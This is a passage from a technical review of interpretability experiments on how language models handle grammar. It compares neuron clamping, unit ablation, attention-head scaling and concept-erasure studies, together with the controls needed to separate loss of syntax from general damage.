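### How matching perplexity helps

In Llama and Mistral, the matched control raised perplexity as much as the selected clamp did but did not ruin agreement, so the clamp's effect on agreement was not simply a result of the overall damage. A random-removal control could not have shown this, because it matches the number of neurons but not the amount of damage.

Matching also limits how the damage can differ. If interventions $A$ and $B$ raise average surprise equally, and $f_c$ is the share of the text that belongs to word class $c$, then

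$$\sum_c f_c\,\Delta h_c^{A} = \sum_c f_c\,\Delta h_c^{B}.$$

If interventions $A$ and $B$ raise perplexity equally, $A$ can harm one class of words more than $B$ does only if it harms another class less. Suppose function words, such as determiners and auxiliaries, make up 40 percent of a text. $A$ adds 1 bit of surprise to each function word and 0.25 bits to every other word, while $B$ adds 0.4 and 0.65 bits. Both add an average of 0.55 bits per word and raise perplexity by 46 percent, but $A$ does much more harm to the function words.

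Kong and colleagues found a shift of this kind in Llama. Clamping the selected neurons added more surprise than the matched control did at determiners, punctuation, auxiliaries and particles, but not at nouns, main verbs, adjectives or adverbs. Because perplexity was only approximately matched, they first subtracted the remaining overall difference. The affected classes include "is", "are", "has" and "have", which change form to agree with their subjects. These classes also resemble those most impaired when Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from BERT.

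*On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs* (2025) reports a related result with a cruder measure. Disabling 5,228 neurons, 1.1 percent of those in a 32-layer model, changed the part of speech of the predicted next word in 41.2 percent of cases, compared with about 3.6 percent for the same number of random neurons. A changed part of speech isn't necessarily an error, since both an adjective and a noun can follow "the". The random control also doesn't show how often the part of speech would change under another intervention that raised perplexity as much.

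The matched control also has weaknesses. Perplexity was matched on Wikipedia text, so the two interventions may still affect short template sentences differently. The control neurons were chosen because their sums roughly follow a bell curve, and they may be unusually unimportant for grammar. A second control could clamp enough randomly chosen neurons to match perplexity. If that also spared grammar, the selected neurons would be the exception in damaging it. If it damaged both grammar and general abilities, the double dissociation would depend on comparing two unusual groups.

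### What the clamp damaged

Llama lost 29 points on Marvin and Linzen's pairs but only 3.7 on BLiMP. BLiMP covers many more phenomena, so its average can hide large losses in a few of them. To locate the losses, Kong and colleagues divided Llama's 32 layers into eight groups of four and clamped the selected neurons in one group at a time. Clamping the early groups did the most damage. On BLiMP, errors rose mainly in ellipsis and subject-verb agreement, with smaller increases in binding and determiner-noun agreement. Clamping additional groups, starting from the first, steadily increased errors, including those on filler-gap dependencies.

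On Marvin and Linzen's pairs, clamping only the first four layers raised the error rate on negative polarity items by about 20 points. That figure may overstate the damage to the model's handling of polarity, because the experiment compared whole sentences, and some of these pairs also differ in their first word ("no" or "most"). Comparing whole sentences might also explain why the matched control raised scores on this collection. Scoring only the word "ever" would test both possibilities.

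An average near 55 percent also doesn't show whether Llama picked verbs at random, always picked the singular or matched the verb to the nearest noun. Separate scores for each combination of singular and plural nouns would distinguish these cases.

The neurons seem to distinguish kinds of words more than positions in a tree. Kong and colleagues identified the similar input vectors that each neuron separated most strongly. One neuron in Pythia 1.4B gave very different sums for "for" and "the", and in eight of its ten most separated pairs, both sums were negative. Other neurons singled out "and", punctuation or past-tense verbs. A model needs such distinctions to build phrases, but it also needs them to predict that a noun may follow "the". The double dissociation is good evidence that these neurons matter especially for grammar, but much weaker evidence that they compute nested structure.

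Further tests suggest that the effect depends on the negative sums. When Kong and colleagues reversed the sign of the negative outputs in the top 2 percent of neurons, without changing their size, perplexity rose from 6.5 to 2,277, far more than when those outputs were set to zero. But zeroing the positive sums raised perplexity more than zeroing the negative ones, so the negative sums account for only part of what these neurons contribute.

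Kong and colleagues also followed a fixed 5 percent of neurons through Pythia's training. Clamping these neurons' negative sums did more harm to grammar at checkpoints where their distributions were further from a bell curve, and neither control showed this trend. Most of the change in the neurons took place over the first 25,000 steps. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) reports that other Pythia models always preferred singular verbs at steps 256 and 512. They learned agreement after about 2,000 steps, within the first 2 percent of training, and their accuracy changed little afterward. So a model may continue to reorganize how it produces agreement after its accuracy has leveled off, and ablating the same neurons at two checkpoints can have different effects even if the undamaged models score the same.

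### Units chosen for each phenomenon

Kong and colleagues chose one group of neurons and tested it on many phenomena. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, selected units separately for each of BLiMP's 67 sets. Each unit is a single coordinate of a hidden vector. Mistral has 32 layers with 4,096 coordinates each, so 1 percent is about 1,310 units.

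For each set, they used half the sentence pairs to find the units whose activation size at the last token differed most reliably between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. They set the top 1 percent of these units to zero and measured accuracy on the other half. Averaged over seven models and all 67 sets, accuracy fell by 7.6 points, compared with 1.7 points when they zeroed random units. The average loss varied widely between models: 20.9 points in Gemma, 12.7 in Mistral, between 3.9 and 5.5 in four others, and only 0.8 in DeepSeek, where the effects were inconsistent.

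The advantage over random units also depends on how much of the model one disables and what value replaces the original. These are the average losses in percentage points:

| Ablation | Selected units | Random units | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% of units set to zero | 5.3 | 1.0 | 4.4 |
| 1% set to zero | 7.6 | 1.7 | 5.9 |
| 5% set to zero | 15.2 | 12.7 | 2.5 |
| 1% set to an average value | 7.9 | 5.8 | 2.1 |

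At 5 percent, random damage accounts for most of the loss. In the last row, Kryvosheieva and colleagues replaced every selected unit's activation with a single number, the average activation over all units and layers at the end of grammatical sentences. This number was almost zero for most of the models but often clearly different from zero in GPT-2 XL. The larger loss with random units may therefore come mostly from models like GPT-2 XL, where the replacement value itself disrupts the model.

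None of these comparisons includes a perplexity-matched control. The selected units may matter more than random ones for predicting words in general, so disabling them could lower many scores, not only BLiMP accuracy. Both studies used Mistral, so their results can be partly compared. Zeroing units chosen separately for each BLiMP set lowered accuracy by 12.7 points on average, while clamping one group of neurons that Kong and colleagues had chosen without any grammar test lowered it by 5.4. Choosing units on BLiMP itself finds more damaging ones, but only the smaller drop has a control that rules out equally large general damage.

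### How much different phenomena share

Kryvosheieva and colleagues then compared the top 1 percent of units for each phenomenon. Two random selections would share 1 percent of their units. When they split a single BLiMP set in half, the selections from the two halves shared 63 to 95 percent, so the method is consistent. Overlap between different sets was high mainly when both tested agreement. The table gives average overlap in percent.

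| Type of agreement | Other sets of the same type | Other types of agreement | Phenomena other than agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun ("these books") | 69 | 22 | 8 |
| Subject and verb | 40 | 23 | 7 |
| Pronoun and antecedent ("herself") | 23 | 15 | 6 |

Sets within most other categories shared few top units. The average overlap was 13 percent for filler-gap dependencies, 7 percent for negative polarity, 5 percent for islands and 2 percent for quantifiers. No unit in any model was in the top 1 percent for all 67 sets. The most widely shared unit, in Gemma, was in the top 1 percent for 52.

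Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a real category inside these models, and they found similar overlap in Russian and, less consistently, in Chinese. Within BLiMP, shared vocabulary and templates probably raise the overlap somewhat. The highest overlap, 86 percent, is between two determiner-noun sets that differ only in whether the ungrammatical sentence changes the noun or the determiner. But units from BLiMP's subject-verb sets also overlapped with units from natural sentences, so templates can't explain all of the overlap.

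Their lexical control is harder to reconcile with a purely syntactic interpretation. They swapped a noun or verb in grammatical sentences for another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the grammar intact. They then looked for the units that responded to the swap. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13 percent. That is a little less than the overlap between different types of agreement, as they point out, but more than the 6 to 8 percent overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Some of the shared units may respond to a change of word, whether or not it affects the grammar.

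*Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Neurons in Multilingual Language Models* (2022) found a cleaner separation by choosing neurons for their effect on the model's output instead of their response to a sentence. In multilingual BERT, the top 30 neurons for agreement overlapped across different sentence structures, but not with the top neurons for semantic plausibility or common two-word sequences.

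Overlap also doesn't show that the shared units serve the same function for each phenomenon. A cross-ablation could test this by disabling the units found for determiner-noun agreement and comparing the loss in subject-verb accuracy with the loss on phenomena that share few units. Kryvosheieva and colleagues acknowledge that the importance of the shared agreement units still needs causal tests. Even a positive result could reflect a shared representation of singular and plural, which determiner-noun agreement needs even when the determiner is right next to its noun, as "these" usually is.

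### Damage to one sentence or both

Kryvosheieva and colleagues also describe an experiment in which Xufeng Duan and coauthors ranked units by how strongly they distinguished grammatical from ungrammatical sentences of one type, relative to other types. Disabling the top-ranked units raised perplexity on grammatical sentences. This shows that the units help to predict those sentences, but not that the model lost any grammar. In Llama and Mistral, the matched control also raised perplexity, and grammatical accuracy hardly fell or even rose. Distinguishing a loss of grammar from worse prediction also requires measuring the effect on ungrammatical sentences.

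In *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?*, Hardy and Padó (2026) searched for features that both respond to a grammatical violation and make the sentence less probable. In Hu and colleagues' terms, such features would represent whether a sentence contains an error, separately from its message. They used sparse autoencoders for six models, ranging from GPT-2 small to a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters. They ranked the features by how much more active they were on BLiMP's ungrammatical sentences than on its grammatical ones, set the top features to zero, and compared the effect with that of removing random features.

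Damage counted as selective if it met three criteria. Removing the features should raise the probability of ungrammatical sentences, and raise it more than removing random features does. It should leave grammatical sentences nearly unchanged, with an average shift in log probability below 0.05 and no significant difference from the random control. It should also affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones. The table shows how many of BLiMP's 13 phenomena passed, with statistical significance, in at least one tested layer.

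| Criterion | GPT-2 small | Gemma 270M | Gemma 1B | Gemma 4B | Qwen 2B | Qwen 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ungrammatical sentences more probable | 9 | 13 | 13 | 8 | 10 | 6 |
| Grammatical sentences stable | 6 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Greater effect on ungrammatical sentences | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| All three in the same layer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only one of the 78 combinations of model and phenomenon met all three criteria. The first criterion alone would have suggested success almost everywhere. The second failed so often because removing the features also changed the probability of grammatical sentences, as these average changes in GPT-2's log probabilities show:

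| Phenomenon | Ungrammatical sentences | Grammatical sentences | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | +0.26 | +0.23 | −0.03 |
| Determiner-noun agreement | +0.19 | +0.05 | −0.14 |
| Filler-gap dependencies | +0.59 | +0.20 | −0.39 |
| Quantifiers | +0.44 | +0.13 | −0.31 |
| Ellipsis | +0.38 | +0.29 | −0.08 |
| Islands | −0.80 | −0.73 | +0.06 |

For subject-verb agreement, removing the features affects both sentences in a pair almost equally, so nearly all of the effect cancels out of the margin between them. The features may respond to anything unusual about a sentence, including the odd vocabulary of BLiMP's templates, in which case removing them would make both sentences more probable. Hardy and Padó likewise conclude that many of the features reflect general fluency.

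However, their third criterion is stricter than it sounds. It is meant to compare how much ablation changed the log probability of each kind of sentence, but the formula subtracts the grammatical sentence's log probability after ablation from the ungrammatical one's. The average is positive only if the damaged model assigns higher log probability to the ungrammatical sentences on average. On determiner-noun agreement, GPT-2's margin for the grammatical sentences shrank from 0.66 to 0.52, which doesn't meet the criterion because the margin is still above zero. On negative polarity, the average was positive even before ablation, because GPT-2 scored the ungrammatical sentences higher by 3.8.

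Comparing the changes directly gives a less negative result. For filler-gap dependencies, the ungrammatical sentences gained almost three times as much as the grammatical ones, while removing random features reduced the margin by only 0.01. The damage is partly selective, but it still fails the second criterion, and it would do so even if the third were changed. The failure could also reflect a poor choice of features. Hardy and Padó suggest that the relevant information may be spread over several layers, or that the autoencoder may have merged it with other features.

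### Disabling and amplifying attention heads

Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, selected attention heads by how often their strongest connection followed a syntactic relation. In "He sat on the chair", a dependency parse links "sat" to "chair" and "chair" to "on". Some heads most often connected directly linked words, like "sat" and "chair", while others most often connected words two links apart, like "sat" and "on".

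They disabled a head by flattening its attention. The first token of a text often receives a large weight whatever it is, so they left that weight alone and divided the rest equally among the other available tokens. If the first token has a weight of 0.4 and there are six others, each of the six gets 0.1. They scored the damaged models on BLiMP and on LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage and needs broad context. GPT-2 XL lost the following numbers of percentage points:

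| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for direct links | 1.35 | 4.70 |
| Top 10% for two-link paths | 4.81 | 25.17 |
| Both groups | 7.11 | 32.99 |

All these losses were larger than when the same number of random heads were flattened, though in Llama this difference was weaker on LAMBADA. Losses on BLiMP and LAMBADA aren't directly comparable, because guessing scores 50 percent on BLiMP but almost nothing on LAMBADA. Even so, flattening heads chosen for their syntactic pattern clearly damaged more than grammar.

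This may be because such heads also have other functions. A head that connects "sat" with "on" could be following syntax or attending to nearby words. Sashida and colleagues checked for the simplest form of the second possibility by leaving out adjacent words. In GPT-2 XL, the best head's success rate for two-link paths of this type fell from 71 to 57 percent, so proximity explains some of the match but not all. They did not flatten heads selected by distance alone. If doing so lowered BLiMP and LAMBADA scores as much, the syntactic pattern would add nothing to the explanation.

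Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, found a small group of attention heads that Pythia 1B uses for several constructions. They gave the model pairs of prompts such as "The man knows who the teacher liked" and "The man knows that the teacher liked". The first can end there, while the second still needs an object such as "her". They then replaced one component's activation with its value from the other prompt to measure how much that component contributes to the model's choice between ending the sentence and adding an object. Across seven filler-gap constructions, including questions, relative clauses and clefts, the same three heads stood out, two in layer 7 and one in layer 9 (counting from zero). A control task that matched capitals to countries gave a different pattern.

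Kumon and Yanaka then strengthened these heads instead of disabling them, and tested the effect on BLiMP pairs whose two sentences had the same number of tokens. Multiplying the heads' outputs by up to 1.5 improved accuracy on most of the filler-gap sets that still had room to improve. It also improved subject-verb agreement, but only in the sets with a distracting noun in a prepositional phrase or relative clause. Accuracy on islands, binding, negative polarity and quantifiers rose noticeably too.

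General damage is a less plausible explanation for an improvement than for a loss. These heads may help carry information across intervening phrases, which both filler-gap dependencies and agreement with a distractor require. Kumon and Yanaka suggest the heads capture hierarchical dependencies more generally. The gains on islands and binding fit that suggestion, since both depend on phrase structure. But gains in so many categories could also mean the heads help the model use context in general. Simple agreement may have failed to improve just because accuracy was already high. Scaling other heads by the same amount would show how unusual the gains are.

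Eight environments for negative polarity items did not share a comparable set of heads. For example, the most important components differed between conditionals, superlatives and negative determiners. Licensing "any" depends on the meaning of each licensor as well as its position, so a model may handle these environments separately. But strengthening the three filler-gap heads improved polarity scores, so the environments may still share a structural step.

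### Agreement and conflict between the experiments

Kryvosheieva and colleagues found low overlap among polarity sets, which fits with Kumon and Yanaka's failure to find a shared polarity mechanism. Hardy and Padó also found no feature that consistently responded to violations across all categories. These results make a single grammar detector unlikely in the tested models. Clamping Kong and colleagues' neurons harmed several phenomena at once, but this is compatible with the other results because all of those phenomena depend on recognizing determiners, auxiliaries and other word classes.

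The evidence on filler-gap dependencies and agreement is less consistent. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that agreement shared few units with other phenomena, but strengthening Kumon and Yanaka's three heads improved performance on filler-gap dependencies, agreement across distractors and several other phenomena. Most of BLiMP's subject-verb sets have no distractor, so the units that respond most to them may have more to do with singular and plural forms than with finding a distant subject. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues separated attention outputs from neuron blocks, agreement relied mainly on the neuron blocks, while filler-gap dependencies, binding and polarity relied more on attention. They take this as a sign that attention handles the longer dependencies. Comparing BLiMP's two distractor sets with its filler-gap sets would test whether the two studies really conflict.

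The findings also differ on which layers matter. Clamping neurons in Llama's early layers did the most harm to subject-verb agreement, but Kryvosheieva and colleagues found the units for it mainly in the final layers. They measured activations at the last token, often several words after the error, so their method favors units that still respond to a violation at the end of the sentence. Clamping instead identifies neurons that later computation depends on. An early neuron that helps identify a determiner can be essential for agreement without responding to an agreement error.

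*Disjoint Processing Mechanisms of Hierarchical and Linear Grammars in Large Language Models* (2025) addresses hierarchy more directly. It identifies the top 1 percent of neurons for judging sentences that follow hierarchical rules and the top 1 percent for sentences that follow rules based on linear order, then ablates each group and compares the losses with those from ablating random neurons. Components for different hierarchical grammars overlapped strongly, while those for linear grammars overlapped very little. The ablations largely supported separate mechanisms in English and Italian, but less consistently in Japanese and in smaller models. But human languages don't normally use rules that depend only on word position, so some of the separation could be due to familiarity rather than hierarchy. Testing both groups of neurons on ordinary agreement, with and without distractors, would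 help distinguish these explanations.

The studies disagree most sharply on whether damage can be specific to grammar. Kong and colleagues found a double dissociation, whereas Hardy and Padó's criteria were almost never met, but the two tests differ. Kong and colleagues compare which abilities are harmed more by each of two equally harmful interventions, while Hardy and Padó require an intervention to leave grammatical sentences almost untouched. Clamping the selected neurons raises perplexity on ordinary text, which is mostly grammatical, so it would probably fail that requirement even in Llama and Mistral. Measuring the change in both sentences of each minimal pair, under the selected clamp and its matched control, would show how much of the grammatical loss remains after subtracting the damage common to both sentences.

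## Which pattern of damage supports which conclusion

Erasing a property may make a model worse at word prediction, at minimal pairs, at both or at neither. Because each pattern has more than one possible cause, the table lists the conclusion each pattern supports, the most serious rival explanation, and a control that helps to distinguish them.

| Pattern | Conclusion supported | Rival explanation | Control |
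|---|---|---|---|
| Word prediction falls, pairs hold | The property helps to predict words, but the model doesn't need it for the grammar tested | A shortcut solves the pairs, or margins shrank without changing sign | Pairs on which the shortcut fails; margins |
| Word prediction holds, pairs fall | The model relies on the property for this grammar | The edit damaged something else the pairs need, such as knowledge of the templates' odd vocabulary | Plausibility pairs built from the same words |
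| Both fall | The property matters to the model's output | General damage | A perplexity-matched control |
| Both hold | The model doesn't rely on the property | The edit missed the information or came at the wrong place | Nonlinear probes on later layers; edits at other layers and words |
| One suite falls alone | The model relies on the property for that phenomenon | That suite had the smallest margins to begin with | Changes in margin; a second suite with different sentences |
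| Only items with attractors fall | The model no longer uses structure to find the subject | These items are the hardest, so any damage shows there first | Accuracy on simple items; whether attractor accuracy is below chance; a perplexity-matched control |

"Holds" should mean that perplexity rises no more than the lost grammar itself would explain. It can't mean that perplexity stays exactly the same, because losing agreement altogether would raise it by about 1 percent.

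Accuracy can also fall mostly on one suite when an edit has lowered the margins on every suite equally. Suppose margins average 3 bits on agreement pairs and 6 on filler-gap pairs, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. An edit that subtracts 2 bits from every margin lowers agreement accuracy from 93 to 69 percent, but filler-gap accuracy only from 99.9 to 97.7. Accuracy alone would wrongly suggest damage specific to agreement. The same can happen with attractor items and simple items.

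A second suite with different sentences helps check whether a result depends on quirks of the first. Kumon and Yanaka found that strengthening certain attention heads improved both agreement across distractors and results on HANS, an inference benchmark that detects reliance on superficial cues to sentence structure. So the benefit was not confined to BLiMP's templates. Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that different kinds of agreement share units, so scores on related suites should tend to fall together. If the score falls on only one of several agreement suites, that suite's vocabulary is worth checking first.

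### An invented study

Suppose a researcher tests a GPT-style model on three groups of 1,000 sentences. The first group has one noun before the verb ("The keys are"), the second has two nouns of the same number ("The keys to the cabinets are"), and the third has an attractor ("The keys to the cabinet are"). Half the subjects in each group are singular, so a general preference for singular or plural verbs cancels out. The researcher tries three edits (A, B and C) and adds a control that raises perplexity as much as edit B does.

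| Edit | Perplexity | One noun | Two nouns, same number | Attractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 99% | 98% | 92% |
| A | 20.5 | 51% | 52% | 50% |
| B | 20.2 | 98% | 97% | 25% |
| C | 20.2 | 54% | 95% | 12% |
| Control for B | 20.2 | 98% | 97% | 90% |

A simple model helps in reading these scores. Suppose that the verb agrees with the subject in a share $h$ of sentences, agrees with the nearest noun in a share $n$, and is a guess in the remaining share $g$. Then

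$$\text{same-number accuracy} = h + n + \tfrac{g}{2}, \qquad \text{attractor accuracy} = h + \tfrac{g}{2}.$$

The difference between the two scores is $n$, and their sum minus 1 is $h$. Before any edit, the verb follows the subject in 90 percent of sentences ($h$) and the nearest noun in 6 percent ($n$). After edit A, 96 percent of the choices are guesses. After edit B, the verb follows the nearest noun in 72 percent of sentences and the subject in 22 percent.

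Edit A has removed information about grammatical number. The model may still identify "keys" as the subject, but without the information that "keys" is plural, it can't reliably choose the matching verb form. A model that had also lost its phrase structure would get the same scores, so accuracy near 50 percent doesn't show whether the model still has that structure.

Edit B is different because a model with no number information could not be wrong 75 percent of the time on a balanced set. The edited model must still have the number of some noun and use it consistently. The one-noun sentences confirm that it can still match a verb to a noun's number. The edit changed which noun it uses, and choosing the subject over a nearer noun is the part of the task that needs structure. The control makes general damage an unlikely cause.

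Edit C lowers attractor accuracy even further, but it also lowers one-noun accuracy almost to chance. This would happen if the edit erased the subject's number and left the other noun's number intact. The model would then use whatever number information remained, even if it could still identify the subject. This damage doesn't show up in sentences whose two nouns have the same number, because the model can get the right answer from the second noun. One-noun accuracy far below 50 percent would probably mean that the edit had reversed number, as Hao and Linzen did deliberately.

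Attractor accuracy of 50 percent can reflect a partial loss of structure rather than guessing. If same-number accuracy were still 98 percent, the formulas would give $h = n = 48$ percent, meaning that the verb took its number from each noun about half the time.

### When nearest-noun agreement has another cause

Even the result of edit B has a rival explanation, which comes from a study of an LSTM. In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) set each of the network's 1,300 units to zero in turn and measured its accuracy on subject-verb agreement. Two units stood out. Zeroing one reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boys near the car greet the guy" from 92 to 48 percent. Zeroing the other reduced accuracy on sentences like "The boy near the cars greets the guy" from 87 to 54 percent. Neither change had much effect on accuracy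 for sentences like "The boy greets the guy".

These two units carry the subject's number over long distances. Many other units encode only the number of the last noun. Removing both long-range units might leave a network that makes verbs agree with the nearest noun, even though its representation of phrases is undamaged. Removing one at a time lowered accuracy to about chance, perhaps because the other was still working. Removing the unit for plural subjects also lowered accuracy from 99 to 78 percent on sentences with two plural nouns, which nearest-noun agreement can't explain.

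The LSTM also has units that track structure. *Mechanisms for Handling Nested Dependencies in Neural-Network Language Models and Humans* (2020) reports that the activity of one such unit follows the link between the main subject and its verb across many constructions. It proposes that these units control when the long-range number units store and release a number. Damage to either kind of unit could make the verb agree with the wrong noun, but only damage to the structural units would be a loss of structure.

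Tests outside agreement can help to distinguish a model that has lost track of where clauses end from one that has lost the subject's number. The first should also do worse on misplaced licensors for "ever" and on filler-gap islands, neither of which requires remembering a noun's number. If edit B didn't change those scores, loss of the stored number would be the better explanation. The researcher could also train a new probe to read the subject's number just before the verb. If the probe succeeds but the verb agrees with the attractor, the number is present at that point and the model isn't using it.

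Varying the distance between the attractor and the verb can also help test whether a model follows a nearest-noun rule. *Assessing the influence of attractor-verb distance on grammatical agreement* (Zacharopoulos, Desbordes and Sablé-Meyer, 2023) varied this distance while keeping sentence length constant. People and two neural networks made more errors when the attractor was closer to the verb, and the networks came close to chance. A strict nearest-noun rule would fail equally at every distance if no other noun came between the attractor and the verb. A gradual change in the error rate suggests competition between the two nouns' numbers.

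Some intact models score below chance too. In *Causal Transformers Perform Below Chance on Recursive Nested Constructions, Unlike Humans*, Lakretz, Desbordes and colleagues (2021) tested four sizes of GPT-2 on sentences with one dependency inside another. The models were nearly always right about "holds" in "The keys that the man holds are red". When three words separated "man" from "holds", as in "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are red", they chose the wrong form more than half the time. "Keys" and "cabinets" are both plural, so the errors don't show which noun the models followed. The problem was mostly limited to this combination of singular and plural nouns, and the models also had a general bias toward plural verbs. Anyone using such sentences to measure the effect of erasure would find below-chance accuracy before making any edit.

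### Why a null result can be wrong

If neither measure worsens after an erasure, the model may not use the property, but it may also have a second copy of it that the erasure missed. *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (Tucker, Eisape and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a vector that contains the same syntactic information twice. A probe needs only one copy, so it may not use the other. If the later layers use the copy that the probe doesn't, an edit guided by the probe won't change the output, even though the model depends on syntax.

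To test whether BERT's vectors contain copies of the same information, Tucker and colleagues split each 768-number vector into halves and estimated how much each half carried about a word's depth in the parse tree. The first half had 2.2 nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and the second had 2.6, but the whole vector had only 2.7. If the halves held separate information, the total would have been 4.8.

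They then trained probes with dropout, which hides a random part of the vector at each training step. Because any one copy of the syntactic information might be hidden, the probe has to learn to use all of them. They edited BERT's vectors until the probe's output matched a chosen parse. One test sentence was "The man saw the girl and the dog ___ tall". If the man saw only the girl, the dog is the subject of the missing verb, which should be "was". If "the girl and the dog" form one phrase, a plural verb becomes more likely. The edit changes how the words are grouped without changing the nouns, so it tests structure better than reversing a noun's number does.

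Edits guided by ordinary depth probes had little or no effect on BERT's choice of verb. Adding 40 percent dropout to the probes made the effect much larger, and it went in the predicted direction. Dropout probes also revealed that a version of BERT trained to answer questions used syntax, which was not detected in an earlier study. Part of the difference came from longer training, since ordinary probes also had a small effect if they were trained for long enough. Dropout made the probes slightly worse at parsing, so better parsing can't explain their larger effects.

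Editing the question-answering model's vectors toward the correct parse also improved its answers to questions like "The person saw the keys by the cabinet which was green. What was green?" Damage to the model is unlikely to explain that improvement.

The one remaining null result came from two versions of BERT trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, which showed no sign of using syntax with or without dropout. But both models always answered that the second sentence followed when tested on the ambiguous sentences. In a further test on HANS, one of them was already 99 percent accurate, so supplying the correct parse could hardly have helped. These results are therefore weak evidence that the models did not use syntax.

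Redundancy within a single vector is less of a problem for complete linear erasers such as *LEACE*, which would remove both copies in Tucker and colleagues' example. But copies at other words survive, for example when an embedded verb also shows the subject's number.

Nonlinear copies survive too. Suppose that two coordinates of a vector have the same sign for plural nouns, as in (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and opposite signs for singular ones, as in (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both classes have an average of (0, 0). No linear classifier can do better than a constant guess, so LEACE changes nothing. But the next layer can compute

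$$|x_1+x_2| = \max(0,\,x_1+x_2)+\max(0,\,-x_1-x_2),$$

which is 2 for every plural and 0 for every singular. Two ordinary neurons are enough to recover the number.

Canby and colleagues found indirect evidence that this matters in BERT. When they edited the masked verb's vector in agreement sentences, nonlinear flips were the most reliable edits in layers 1 to 9, and a linear flip was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. BERT may therefore encode number less linearly in the earlier layers.

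Nonlinear erasers could close this gap, but they are more likely to remove other information too. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) presents a gradual nonlinear eraser and tracks how much useful information is lost as erasure proceeds. Less is lost in more capable models, whose vectors keep different properties better separated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods offer limited guarantees of complete removal, and proposes a method that learns a new representation independent of the concept.

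An eraser that hides a property like grammatical number from every possible classifier must also hide some information about which word a vector represents. "Scissors" is always plural, so if a vector still identified the word as "scissors", a sufficiently powerful classifier could infer its number.

Later layers can also rebuild what an edit removes, as BERT's did with part of speech when the model could see the word, but they do not always do so. When Elazar and colleagues masked the word and erased part of speech from layer 2, probes on the later layers never exceeded 42 percent accuracy, compared with 32 percent for always guessing the most common class. Training a new probe on each later layer shows whether recovery has happened, and concept scrubbing helps prevent it.

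An edit can have no effect because it comes too late or too early. In BERT, erasing number from the subject does nothing once that information has spread to other words. At the masked verb, Lasri and colleagues found no number information in the input and a steady increase over the first seven layers, so an early edit there has almost nothing to remove. A researcher who sees no effect from erasing clause membership at a given layer and word could erase number there as a positive control. If agreement accuracy then falls, an edit at that point can at least affect the verb, which makes the null result for clause membership more convincing.

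### Why a drop can be misleading

Kumar and colleagues showed that accuracy can fall even if the model never used the erased property. For example, suppose a representation has two coordinates. The first is 1 if a verb's subject is plural and −1 if it is singular. The second is 2 if the word is inside a relative clause and −2 if it is outside. The model chooses the verb from the sign of the first coordinate and ignores the second.

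A researcher who wants to erase clause membership should remove the direction (0, 1). But if inside words near the classifier's boundary tend to have plural subjects, the classifier will give number some weight too. Suppose it learns the direction (0.6, 0.8). Projecting it out has these effects:

| Word | Before | After | Verb chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural subject, inside | (1, 2) | (−0.32, 0.24) | singular, wrong |
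| Plural subject, outside | (1, −2) | (1.6, −1.2) | plural, right |
| Singular subject, inside | (−1, 2) | (−1.6, 1.2) | singular, right |
| Singular subject, outside | (−1, −2) | (0.32, −0.24) | plural, wrong |

If the four cases are equally common, agreement accuracy drops from 100 to 50 percent. The researcher might wrongly conclude that the model had relied on clause membership, when in fact it had ignored it. Removing a random direction from a large vector would usually do less harm, so the random-removal control would not reveal the mistake.

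Errors in sentences without an attractor would reveal that the eraser had also removed grammatical number, because these errors don't depend on the number of any other noun. Balancing the eraser's training data also helps, so that singular and plural subjects are equally common inside and outside clauses. Kumar and colleagues found that INLP removed more of the information needed for a task as the correlation between the task and the erased concept grew. When the correlation was strong enough, their classifiers' accuracy fell to chance.

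Kumar and colleagues regard this as a flaw in amnesic probing generally. Canby and colleagues think the criticism applies mainly to removing properties, not to flipping them. In BERT's last layer, INLP at its most reliable setting scored 0.33 out of 1 for completeness in changing the subject's number and 0.78 for preserving the number of the noun before the verb. AlterRep, the flipping method that Ravfogel and colleagues used for relative clauses, scored 1.00 and 0.72. INLP's main weakness in this test was leaving the subject's number in place, which would tend to produce false null results instead of false drops.

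However, the completeness score may underrate INLP. Canby and colleagues trained their probes only on ordinary vectors, so a probe might give a confident answer about grammatical number even if INLP has removed that information from the vector.

Even a perfect eraser can give misleading results when properties are correlated. Elazar and colleagues mention that a word's position in the sentence is correlated with its syntactic function. An eraser trained on ordinary text to remove clause membership might therefore also remove some information about position. Erasing position first would help separate the two.

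### Vectors that never occur naturally

An intervention can also put the model in a state that no ordinary sentence produces. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, prove that this is almost unavoidable when researchers swap coordinates between vectors. Suppose natural vectors fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin, which includes (1, 0) and (0, 1). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is about 1.41 from the origin. Grant and colleagues found similar departures from natural vectors with three common intervention methods in real language models.

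Some of these departures are harmless because later layers don't use them. Others activate pathways that the model doesn't normally use. That is no objection to the claim that an edit can change the verb, but it is a serious objection to the claim that the model ordinarily selects verbs this way.

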